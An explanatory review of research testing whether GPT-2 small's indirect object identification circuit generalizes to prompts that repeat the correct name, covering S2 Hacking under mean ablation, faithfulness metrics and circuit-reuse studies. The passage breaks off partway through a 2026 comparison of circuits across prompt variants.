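# Does the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small generalize? The tests by Nainani and colleagues

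## What was the indirect-object circuit said to do, and why doubt that it generalizes?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. One common form of explanation is a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose to explain how the model does one task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They found it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. By 2024 it had become the most studied circuit in any language model, according to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

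In November 2024 Jatin Nainani, Sankaran Vaidyanathan, AJ Yeung, Kartik Gupta and David Jensen, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran the circuit on prompts where it should have failed if the published account of it was right. It still gave the correct name, in large part because of the way researchers test circuits.

### The task and the rule

A typical IOI prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The expected next word is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). John is the subject (S) and appears twice, at positions S1 and S2. The word after the first "John", "went", is at position S1+1, and the final "to", where the model predicts the next word, is at position END. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and either person could come first.

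Their claim was that GPT-2 small implements a three-step rule:

1. List the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop every name that is repeated (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The rule works on every prompt the templates can produce, because each contains exactly one name that isn't repeated. It gives no answer when both names are repeated.

Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference. A language model assigns a number, the logit, to each possible next word, and the logit difference is the logit for IO minus the logit for S. A positive value means the model rated IO, the correct name, as more likely. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time. The measure compares only these two names. When all possible next words are counted, the model gave the correct name an average probability of 49%.

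### How the signal travels

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026). An attention head moves information between word positions. At each position, it compares a "query" with a "key" at that position and every earlier one, and the closer the match, the more strongly it attends there. It then brings over a "value" from the positions it attends to. Heads in later layers can use the output of earlier heads, so heads can form chains. The name "8.6" means layer 8, head 6, counting from zero.

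In the Mary and John sentence, Previous Token heads first write information about the first "John" at the next word, "went". At the second "John" (S2), Induction heads use that information to attend back to "went", while Duplicate Token heads attend directly to the first "John". Both groups write at S2 that the name has occurred before, and where.

Four S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry this information from S2 to END, where it alters the queries of the three Name Mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). The Name Mover heads attend to names earlier in the sentence and raise the score of whichever name they attend to. The altered queries make these heads attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary".

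The full list has 26 entries, with the positions that Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) give in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. These entries form the base circuit, the starting point for Nainani and colleagues' comparisons.

| Type | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | Copy information about S to the next word |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Detect that S has appeared before |
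| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Detect the same repetition by way of S1+1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Turn the Name Movers away from S |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Mostly copy names when the Name Movers are off |

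The position column is part of the circuit's definition. Head 3.0 runs at every word of the prompt, but only its output at S2 belongs to the circuit. This restriction looks harmless on ordinary IOI prompts, where a name recurs only at S2, but it causes problems when a prompt repeats the other name too.

The Negative Name Movers lower the score of the correct answer, which puzzled their discoverers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later found that one of them, head 10.7, does this on text in general. When earlier components already predict a word that appears in the context, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. This accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Movers when they switched off all three Name Movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over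 the copying. McDougall and colleagues traced 39% of this compensation to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the copying stops. Switching off a component can therefore change what the rest of the model does, which complicates any test that relies on switching components off.

It is less clear what information the S-Inhibition heads carry. Wang and colleagues separated two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Replacing the name signal with that of a random name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, while reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99. So the position signal matters more, but they could not say exactly what it encoded. They guessed that it was the distance between S1 and S2.

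Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the signal records whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". They replaced the outputs of the two induction layers with outputs from very different prompts, which had other names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. All 15 templates join the two names with "and", so at least this part of the mechanism relies on a feature of the prompt format that is not part of the three-step rule.

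### How the circuit was found and tested

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching, which replaces the signal along one connection with the signal from another prompt. To measure how head A affects head B, they proceeded as follows:

- They ran the model on an IOI prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", and saved every head's output.
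- They ran the IOI prompt again with all heads frozen at their saved outputs, except A, which received its output from the three-name prompt. They recorded the input that B would now get.
- They ran the IOI prompt a last time, changed only that input to B, and let everything after it recompute.

If the logit difference drops, the connection from A to B was helping. Testing direct connections to the output picked out the Name Movers. Testing connections to the Name Movers' queries then picked out the S-Inhibition heads, and so on back to the start of the sentence.

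Path patching tests one connection at a time. To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over a set of reference prompts, a method called mean ablation. They then checked whether the circuit still did the task. Setting the outputs to zero would be simpler, but later components may depend on their usual level.

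The choice of reference prompts matters because averages over ordinary IOI prompts would still contain the information that a name is repeated, though not which name. An early version of the work used such averages, and switching off the Duplicate Token and Induction heads then seemed to do little damage. The published version averages over prompts with three unrelated names, taken from the same template to keep the grammar constant. The MLPs, the model's other main type of component, stay switched on throughout.

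When the rest of the model was ablated, the circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a recovery of 87%. Researchers call this match between circuit and model faithfulness. Nainani and colleagues measure it by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's, with 1 as the ideal.

A high score here is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues also built a deliberately naive circuit, without the Negative and Backup Name Movers and with fewer of the early heads, and its average logit difference came within 0.1 of the model's. They therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from both should leave them with similar scores. The scores did stay close when they removed random sets of heads or whole types of head. But a greedy search, which built up sets one head at a time to widen the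 gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference. These sets mixed heads of several types and were hard to interpret. Under this search, the full circuit did about as badly as the naive one.

Miller and colleagues add that a circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it as a set of heads, and ablated those heads at every position except the listed ones. Other reasonable ways of testing the same circuit can give markedly different scores.

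The circuit's predictions didn't always match the model's, even on the kind of sentence it was designed for. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases among a million pairings of an IOI prompt with a replacement prompt. The predictions differed most when the object was romantic, a kiss or a necklace. Their test was harsher than the original because the replacement prompt could differ in place and object as well as in names, which may explain some of the divergence.

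But Zhang and colleagues reached a compatible result by a different method. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of their 100,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuit matched nearly all of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. In a follow-up on new prompts, they restored some of the omitted heads at particular positions, and the circuit then reproduced 137 more of the model's errors. When they replaced the object word with "snack" in the information those heads supplied, the output changed to the correct name in 107 of those 137 cases. The model's choice of name depends in part on what is being given, which the three-step rule does not account for.

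### Prompts that break the rule

Wang and colleagues were the first to try sentences outside the rule. Since the circuit finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, they reasoned that repeating both names should cause the model to make errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the opening and "John gave a bottle of milk to". As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John, which lengthens the prompt but leaves Mary as the only unrepeated name.

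| Prompts | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of S (control) | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of IO | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause. The harm comes from repeating the correct name, as the account of the circuit predicts. Wang and colleagues presented this result as an example of how their explanation can be used, but conceded that someone could have found such prompts without it.

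The same numbers can also be read as evidence that the model does not strictly follow the rule. A model that only dropped repeated names would have no name left on these prompts, so it should do no better than chance. GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name more than three times out of four, so either it was applying something looser than the rule or some other process was helping.

Wang and colleagues had one clue to how the circuit behaves on the altered prompts: the S-Inhibition heads attended to the second mention of IO as well as to S2, a pattern that does not occur in the prompts they had used to derive the circuit. They measured the error rates on the full model, with nothing switched off, and left the circuit's behaviour on such prompts to future work.

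Nainani and colleagues took up that question two years later with prompts they called DoubleIO and TripleIO, in which the correct name appears two or three times. They started with three ways a model might handle a new prompt format. If it used the same components in the same way, the original explanation would still hold. If the same components behaved differently, the list of heads would still be correct, but the description of what they do would have to change. If the model relied on different components, the base circuit would explain only one sentence pattern. The stray attention to the second "Mary" fits the second possibility best, though where a head attends doesn't establish what it contributes to the answer.

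## Why did the circuit succeed on prompts where its rule fails?

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, in which the subject still appears twice. Sentences of the two kinds look like this:

- DoubleIO: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired. John gave a drink to"
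- TripleIO: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired and Mary sat down. John gave a drink to"

The right continuation is still "Mary", but the IOI rule can't produce it. In the DoubleIO sentence, step 1 lists Mary, John, Mary and John. Step 2 drops every repeated name, which removes both, so step 3 has nothing to output. The TripleIO list contains one more "Mary", and step 2 empties it too.

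A looser rule, "drop whichever name occurs most often", does no better, because it gives a tie on DoubleIO and the wrong answer on TripleIO, where "Mary" is the most frequent name. Nainani and colleagues mistakenly write that the subject is the most frequent name in TripleIO prompts.

### The circuit outscored the model

Nainani and colleagues ran the full model and the base circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. The last column below gives the absolute gap between the two scores, which is how Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness.

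| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness (circuit ÷ model) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | 0.365 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 0.604 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 1.947 |

The model does worse on the changed prompts, and on TripleIO its margin is only about a third of its usual size. The circuit's score is slightly lower than usual on DoubleIO and at its usual level on TripleIO.

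A circuit should explain what the model does, including what it does badly, so high circuit scores on these prompts don't show that the circuit is a good explanation. Something in GPT-2 small shifts its answer towards "John" on these prompts, and the circuit does not contain it. On TripleIO, the base circuit describes the model's margin less accurately than a circuit with no preference between the two names would. The base circuit misses the model's result by 1.947, while a circuit with no preference would score 0 and miss it by 1.227.

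The drop in the model's score depends on wording as well as repetition. Wang and colleagues' adversarial prompts also mentioned each name twice, but the model's logit difference on them was 1.23, compared with 2.118 on DoubleIO.

Nainani and colleagues also give a figure of about 89% for the model on DoubleIO prompts. It matches the logistic function of the average logit difference, 1/(1 + e^(−2.118)) ≈ 0.89. (Their text has 2.138 where their table has 2.118, but both convert to 89%.) For a single prompt, this conversion gives the probability of the correct name when only the two names are considered. Applied to an average over many prompts, it does not give the share of prompts the model got right. On Wang and colleagues' ordinary prompts, the average of 3.56 converts to 97%, but the model was right on 99.3% of them.

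### S2 Hacking

Nainani and colleagues traced the mismatch to the positions at which the test lets each head run. In the DoubleIO sentence above, the second "Mary" is at position IO2 and the second "John" is at S2. In the full model, the signal travels as follows:

1. At IO2, the Duplicate Token and Induction heads detect that "Mary" has occurred before. At S2, they detect the same about "John".
2. At END, the S-Inhibition heads pick up both findings.
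3. The Name Movers receive signals against both names. They still favour "Mary", but by less than on an ordinary prompt.

In the circuit, the first step changes and the others follow from it:

1. At S2, the Duplicate Token and Induction heads detect the repeated "John" as before. At IO2, mean ablation replaces their outputs with averages, which erases what they had detected about "Mary".
2. At END, the S-Inhibition heads find only the repetition of "John".
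3. The Name Movers turn away from "John" and copy "Mary" with nearly their usual confidence.

The Induction heads miss "Mary" for a second reason: the circuit keeps the Previous Token heads they depend on only at the word after the first "John".

Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking. The ablation removes the information that the indirect object's name is also repeated. The circuit then in effect processes the DoubleIO prompt as an ordinary IOI prompt, with one repeated name and one unrepeated name, so the three-step rule works again.

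They checked this account on individual heads with two measures. The confidence ratio is the strength of a head's response to the subject divided by the strength of its response to the indirect object, so a ratio above 1 means that the head responds more strongly to the subject. Functional faithfulness compares how a single head does its job in the circuit with how it does so in the full model.

The two runs differ at head 3.0, a Duplicate Token head, and at heads 5.5 and 5.9, which are Induction heads. In the full model these heads respond to both repetitions, but the circuit keeps only their output at S2. The difference then appears downstream in head 8.6, an S-Inhibition head, even though the circuit includes that head at the right position. Its confidence ratio is near 1 in the full model, where it acts against both names, and above 2 in the circuit, where it acts mainly against "John".

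If every S-Inhibition head behaved like 8.6, the full model would have little basis for preferring "Mary". But heads 7.3 and 7.9 still favour the subject even when the full model processes both repetitions. Their signal reduces the Name Movers' attention to "John", which would explain why the model does fairly well on prompts where the rule fails. However, the ratio measures only what a head responds to, not how much these two heads contribute to the final answer.

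This account relies on the S-Inhibition heads getting their information from the earlier heads, and two members of the 2024 team later found further evidence for that link. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 ordinary IOI prompts and replaced the outputs of heads, singly and in pairs, with outputs from three-name prompts. In all 36 pairings of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head, replacing either head's output reduced the effect of replacing the other's, as one would expect if the two work in series.

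### How the test supplied the answer

The base circuit keeps its Duplicate Token and Induction heads only at S2, but on a DoubleIO prompt the indirect object's name also recurs, at IO2. To keep S2 and ablate IO2, the experimenter has to know which of the two repeated names is the subject, and so the wrong answer. The test therefore builds into the circuit information that the model has to compute. If the experimenter kept the same heads at IO2 and ablated them at S2, the heads would flag "Mary", and the circuit would presumably answer "John".

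Wang and colleagues made position part of the circuit's definition, so Nainani and colleagues were testing the circuit as published. But "S2" can be applied to new prompts in two ways. It can mean the second mention of the subject, or any position where a name recurs. The two readings agree on ordinary prompts but differ on DoubleIO prompts, where only the second fits a rule of dropping every repeated name.

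Even on ordinary prompts, the result depends on choices like this one. Miller and colleagues varied the way of testing the IOI circuit and recorded how much of the model's logit difference it recovered:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Replace outputs with those from a single three-name prompt, not an average | Lower |
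| Stop distinguishing between word positions | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis ablates connections and distinguishes between token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, so a circuit can outscore the full model even when the prompts are unchanged. Distinguishing between positions raised the score even on prompts where only one name is repeated.

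Results also varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. On some prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference. This can happen when the model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because the ratio then divides by a number close to zero. It is therefore useful to check the absolute gap as well as the ratio, particularly on prompts such as TripleIO, where the model's logit difference is small.

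Miller and colleagues argue that no neutral test exists to settle these differences. They demonstrate this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so that the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. One of them computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but replacing its signal with the signal from another input changes nothing, so the circuit can do without it. They write that "the ablation partly determines the task." On a DoubleIO prompt, the model has to choose between two repeated names, but the ablation leaves the circuit with the easier task of avoiding the only name that still counts as repeated.

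The part of the model that the test removes doesn't have a fixed effect either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 118 heads outside the circuit, again on ordinary prompts. This lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit's 26 heads were working, but raised it by 1.08 when they were already switched off. The 118 heads therefore push the output toward the correct name when the circuit is working and toward the wrong name when it is off. A standard faithfulness test measures only their effect while the circuit is working.

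### The same circuit misses the model's ordinary errors

In tests that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, the base circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors on ordinary IOI prompts. These errors barely affect the circuit's average score because they make up fewer than 1% of prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, measured relative to an empty circuit, and it made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right.

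Changing the ablation method did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues used outputs from single three-name prompts instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2% and its faithfulness to 0.644. They also tried three circuits from automatic search methods, all designed to match the model's whole output, right or wrong, but under mean ablation these circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

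The base circuit matched far fewer of the model's errors than of its correct answers, and little of that difference arises because errors are close calls that a small disturbance could flip. Zhang and colleagues were able to pair 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers where the model's preference for its answer was equally strong to within 0.1 logits. On these pairs, the base circuit matched 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors.

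They then searched 3,574 possible additions to the circuit, each a head at a particular position, and selected 63. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, these additions raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Biasing the circuit towards the subject's name, with the same loss in correct answers, reproduced 20.4%. The selected heads therefore carry information about which particular prompts the model will get wrong.

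Most of that information passes through parts already in the circuit. The restored heads change how the S-Inhibition heads read the repeated name, and therefore the signal they send. When Zhang and colleagues passed only this altered signal to the base circuit's Name Movers, they produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. A second route starts with five heads in the model's first layer, which affect how later heads find the correct name. This route alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Two of the five, heads 0.1 and 0.10, already belong to the base circuit, but only at S2, and the errors depend on what they do at the position of the correct name.

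In S2 Hacking, the ablation erases the repetition of the correct name. That can't be the cause here, because the correct name appears only once. The ablation instead removes other information, some of it about the object in the sentence. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso guessed that parts of the model outside the circuit stay inactive until a romantic object appears. Zhang and colleagues' object test, which replaced the original word with "snack", gives that idea some support but doesn't identify which property of the object matters. In both cases, the ablation removes influences that push the model towards the wrong name, and the circuit becomes more accurate than the model it is meant to explain.

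The repair covers only one circuit and one set of additions, and it leaves about a quarter of the errors unexplained. On a further 5,200 prompts, it lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.85 percentage points, more than the half point that Zhang and colleagues had set as their limit. They treat reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test, since a circuit could reach the model's wrong answer in a different way.

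## Does GPT-2 small reuse the same components on the changed prompts?

The base circuit scored high on DoubleIO and TripleIO because of S2 Hacking, so those scores can't show how GPT-2 small itself handles such prompts. Nainani and colleagues therefore built a new circuit for each kind of prompt. They restored some of the paths that the original test had switched off and searched the whole model again for heads that affect the answer. They concluded that the model reuses every head in the base circuit and only adds inputs from the extra mentions of the correct name.

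### Restoring the missing paths

Researchers often describe a circuit as a graph. Its nodes are components, here attention heads, and its edges are the connections that carry information between them. Nainani and colleagues count 26 nodes and 110 edges in the base circuit.

For DoubleIO, Nainani and colleagues added ten edges from IO2, the second mention of "Mary", with two for each of the three Duplicate Token heads and the two Previous Token heads. For TripleIO, they kept these edges and added ten more from IO3, the third mention. They added no heads for either prompt type.

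| Circuit | Heads | Edges | Edges shared with base circuit | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, on ordinary IOI | 26 | 110 | – | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 26 | 120 | 91.7% | 2.118 | 1.621 | 0.765 |
| TripleIO | 26 | 130 | 84.6% | 1.227 | 0.974 | 0.79 |

(For TripleIO, Nainani and colleagues' table prints a faithfulness of 0.778, but 0.974/1.227 is 0.79, the figure in their text.)

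With the extra edges, the circuits no longer outscore the model. The gap between circuit and model shrinks from 1.947 to 0.253 on TripleIO, but only from 0.604 to 0.497 on DoubleIO. On DoubleIO, the base circuit's preference for "Mary" was stronger than the model's, and the new circuit's is weaker. Both new circuits recover a smaller share of the model's score than the base circuit did on the original prompts, so parts of the model outside them still help it choose the correct name.

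The overlap figures follow largely from how Nainani and colleagues built the circuits. They started with the base circuit and only added edges, so each new circuit had to contain all 26 heads. The edge figures are 110/120 and 110/130. Each extra mention of "Mary" adds ten edges, so a prompt with four mentions would lower the overlap to 110/140, or 79%, even if the model treated every mention alike. A head applies the same weights at every position, so the new edges represent existing heads acting on another word. Counting edges without regard to position could put the overlap at or near 100%.

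Nainani and colleagues don't report tests of completeness or minimality for the new circuits. A minimality test checks whether a circuit includes parts it doesn't need. Wang and colleagues tested each head in the base circuit by finding a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the head itself then changed the score. Every head changed it by at least 1% of the original logit difference. Without a similar test on the changed prompts, we can't rule out that a head contributes nothing on DoubleIO but still counts towards the 100% overlap. It's also unclear whether all ten added edges matter.

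### Searching the whole model

The path patching is better evidence for reuse because it could have identified different heads. Nainani and colleagues ran it over all 144 heads on the changed prompts, working back from the output as Wang and colleagues had done. They found the same Name Mover heads, S-Inhibition heads and earlier heads.

They also found that signals from IO2, the second "Mary", pass through the usual heads and make the model less likely to give the correct answer, "Mary". Wang and colleagues had seen the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", but they lacked causal evidence of this effect. The S2 Hacking account also predicts the effect for the full model.

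The search is better at finding heads with strong effects than at ruling out weaker ones. Because it tests one connection at a time and averages over many prompts, it can miss heads that matter only on some prompts or only in combination with others. Zhang and colleagues had to add such heads to the base circuit before it reproduced most of the model's errors. The model makes far more errors when both names recur.

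The eight Backup Name Movers, nearly a third of the 26 heads, are also hard to confirm this way because most of them copy little while the main Name Movers are working. The evidence for reuse is therefore strongest for the main chain, which runs from the early heads through the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers.

### Head 2.2 as the decision point

Reuse doesn't explain how the model still prefers "Mary". Once the early heads have marked both names as repeated, the model needs another way to tell them apart. Nainani and colleagues propose that head 2.2, one of the Previous Token heads, does this by favouring whichever name came first in the sentence. They base this on the head's attention patterns, its direct effects and a comparison of the two name orders.

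However, Nainani and colleagues did not alter the head's preference and check whether the model's answer changed. That intervention would distinguish a head that helps determine the answer from one that merely responds to name order.

Their paper also describes head 2.2 in two incompatible ways. One description implies that the head favours the name that comes first, while an appendix says that it always favours the subject. The two agree when the subject comes first, but in "When Mary and John went to the store", where John is the subject, the head would favour Mary under the first description and John under the second.

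A preference for the first name also could not determine the answer by itself. Either person can come first, so a head with this preference would help in one order and hurt in the other unless later heads accounted for the order. If the appendix is right, the head already separates the subject from the indirect object in the model's third layer, and it is unclear how it does so with only two layers before it.

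Name order does matter elsewhere in the model. The signal that Kissane and colleagues traced to the word "and" depends on it, and Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that the same heads receive different signals depending on which name comes first. These results make it plausible that order plays some role here, but neither is specific to head 2.2.

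### Shared heads and shared algorithms

Even if the same heads causally affect the output on all three kinds of prompt, they might not carry out the same algorithm on each. The three-step rule can't be the shared algorithm, because it gives no output on DoubleIO. Each head may instead do its usual job on more input, in which case the answer would depend on the relative strength of the signals against the two names.

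An earlier comparison shows how much a high overlap can conceal. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. GPT-2 small did poorly on this task, so they used the larger GPT-2 Medium and first reproduced the IOI circuit there.

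They ran path patching on both tasks and kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word (the name, or "pencil") and mover heads copy an answer from the text.

The circuits differ in the step just before the mover heads. In IOI, three inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the wrong name. In Colored Objects, three other heads, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers, pass the mover heads information about which object the question is about. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, roughly chance among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%. An overlap percentage counts every head equally, so it can be high even when the heads that select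 the answer are different.

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the IOI mechanism would work on the Colored Objects task. The three inhibition heads were active on this task, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI account predicts.

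This is stronger evidence than overlap because it shows that the link between inhibition heads and mover heads still works on very different text. But the researchers had to specify for the heads which colours were wrong, much as the test of the base circuit specified which name was the subject. Without this intervention, the model didn't use the inhibition heads to solve the task.

The 78% overlap would mean little if any two tasks shared most of their heads, so Merullo and colleagues compared the IOI circuit with those for two more tasks. In one, the model must give a plausible end year for an event, given its start year. Only 3 of the 18 components in that circuit (17%) also belonged to the IOI circuit. In the other, the model must name a country's capital, and 4 of the 16 components (25%) were shared. These two percentages are shares of each task's own circuit, while the 78% uses a different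 denominator. Calculated the same way, Colored Objects would share 25 of its 28 heads with IOI, or 89%. The contrast is therefore larger than the published figures suggest, although Merullo and colleagues concede that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

In still larger models, the tasks share fewer heads. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the output in each task. IOI and Colored Objects had five of these in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role on both tasks, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover. So a model can use similar operations for two tasks even when the most important heads are different.

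### Are the shared components specific to the task?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object that studies such as Merullo and colleagues' don't separate two explanations for why tasks share a component: the model may use the same algorithm for both tasks, or the component may be necessary for almost everything the model does.

To separate these, they studied six tasks: IOI, two-digit addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five models with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every component and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept on at least half of its prompts.

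They did this with two automatic scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both estimate how much a component matters by comparing its activity on a prompt with its activity on an altered version that has a different answer. They scored either attention heads and whole MLP blocks, or individual MLP neurons.

They measured two properties:

- **Consistency** is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
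- **Specificity** is how much more a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. Li and Subramani switched off a task's circuit, recorded the fall in accuracy on 200 new prompts, and subtracted the average fall on the same task when they switched off each of the other five circuits.

| | Consistency, median (EAP-IG / RelP) | Specificity gap, percentage points (EAP-IG / RelP) |
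|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| Neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were therefore consistent from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were less consistent, but removing a task's own circuit did much more damage than removing another's, except on IOI, where removing it left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced components' outputs with averages instead of zeros.

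In the Gemma 2 models, EAP-IG produced identical circuits for IOI and Boolean logic, two tasks with no obvious algorithm in common. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and three of them were attention heads. One of these heads put 47% of its attention on the names in IOI prompts and 34% on the digits in addition problems. It seems to pick out whatever tokens matter for the task, so its presence in both circuits is poor evidence that the model solves the two tasks in the same way.

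These results don't transfer directly to GPT-2 small. Much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks, which made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma 2 models. Nainani and colleagues compared only attention heads, so MLP blocks can't have inflated their figures. The scoring method also made a large difference. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared on average 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Merullo and colleagues note that in GPT-2 small the circuit for the end-year task shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit, so the IOI heads are not just heads that every task requires.

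The overlap in heads doesn't by itself show that the model uses the same algorithm. DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts are so similar to ordinary IOI prompts that many of the same heads would probably be active whatever algorithm the model used. What the heads do is better evidence of a shared mechanism, especially the finding that the second "Mary" sends a signal against "Mary" along the usual route.

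Even that is consistent with several algorithms. In all three kinds of prompt, the subject is the last name before the blank, so a model that avoided the most recent name would always be right. It could do this with the same S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads, while the repetition signals only made it more or less confident. Prompts that mention "Mary" again after the second "John" would help to test for this strategy, since avoiding the most recent name would then produce the wrong answer.

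## Do later tests find one circuit or several across prompts?

Nainani and colleagues started from a known circuit and looked for its parts on new prompts. In 2026, other researchers searched for a circuit separately on each kind of prompt and compared the results. Some concluded that a model uses several mechanisms for one task, while others concluded that it uses one mechanism that many different circuits can describe.

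### Swapping circuits between kinds of prompt

The most direct comparison comes from Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They found a separate circuit for each of seven IOI variants, using 600 prompts per variant:

- ordinary prompts with the correct name first, with the subject first, and with both orders mixed
- passive prompts, which end "John was given a drink by"
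- three-name prompts, where two people do the giving and the third is the answer
- filler prompts, with an extra clause such as "Mary was talking on the phone"
- letter prompts, with "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names

The filler prompts are the same kind as DoubleIO prompts, since both people's names appear twice. GPT-2 small was right on 68.4% of them, compared with about 99% of ordinary prompts.

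To build each circuit, Rai and colleagues scored every connection between attention heads and MLP blocks with EAP-IG, one of the automatic methods that Li and Subramani used. They kept the top 5%, or about 1,600 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections. They then ran the circuit on 200 new prompts, while all other connections carried signals from an altered prompt in which a random name replaced the second "John". Their faithfulness score is

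(circuit − empty) / (model − empty)

where each term is a logit difference and "empty" is the model with every connection switched off in this way.

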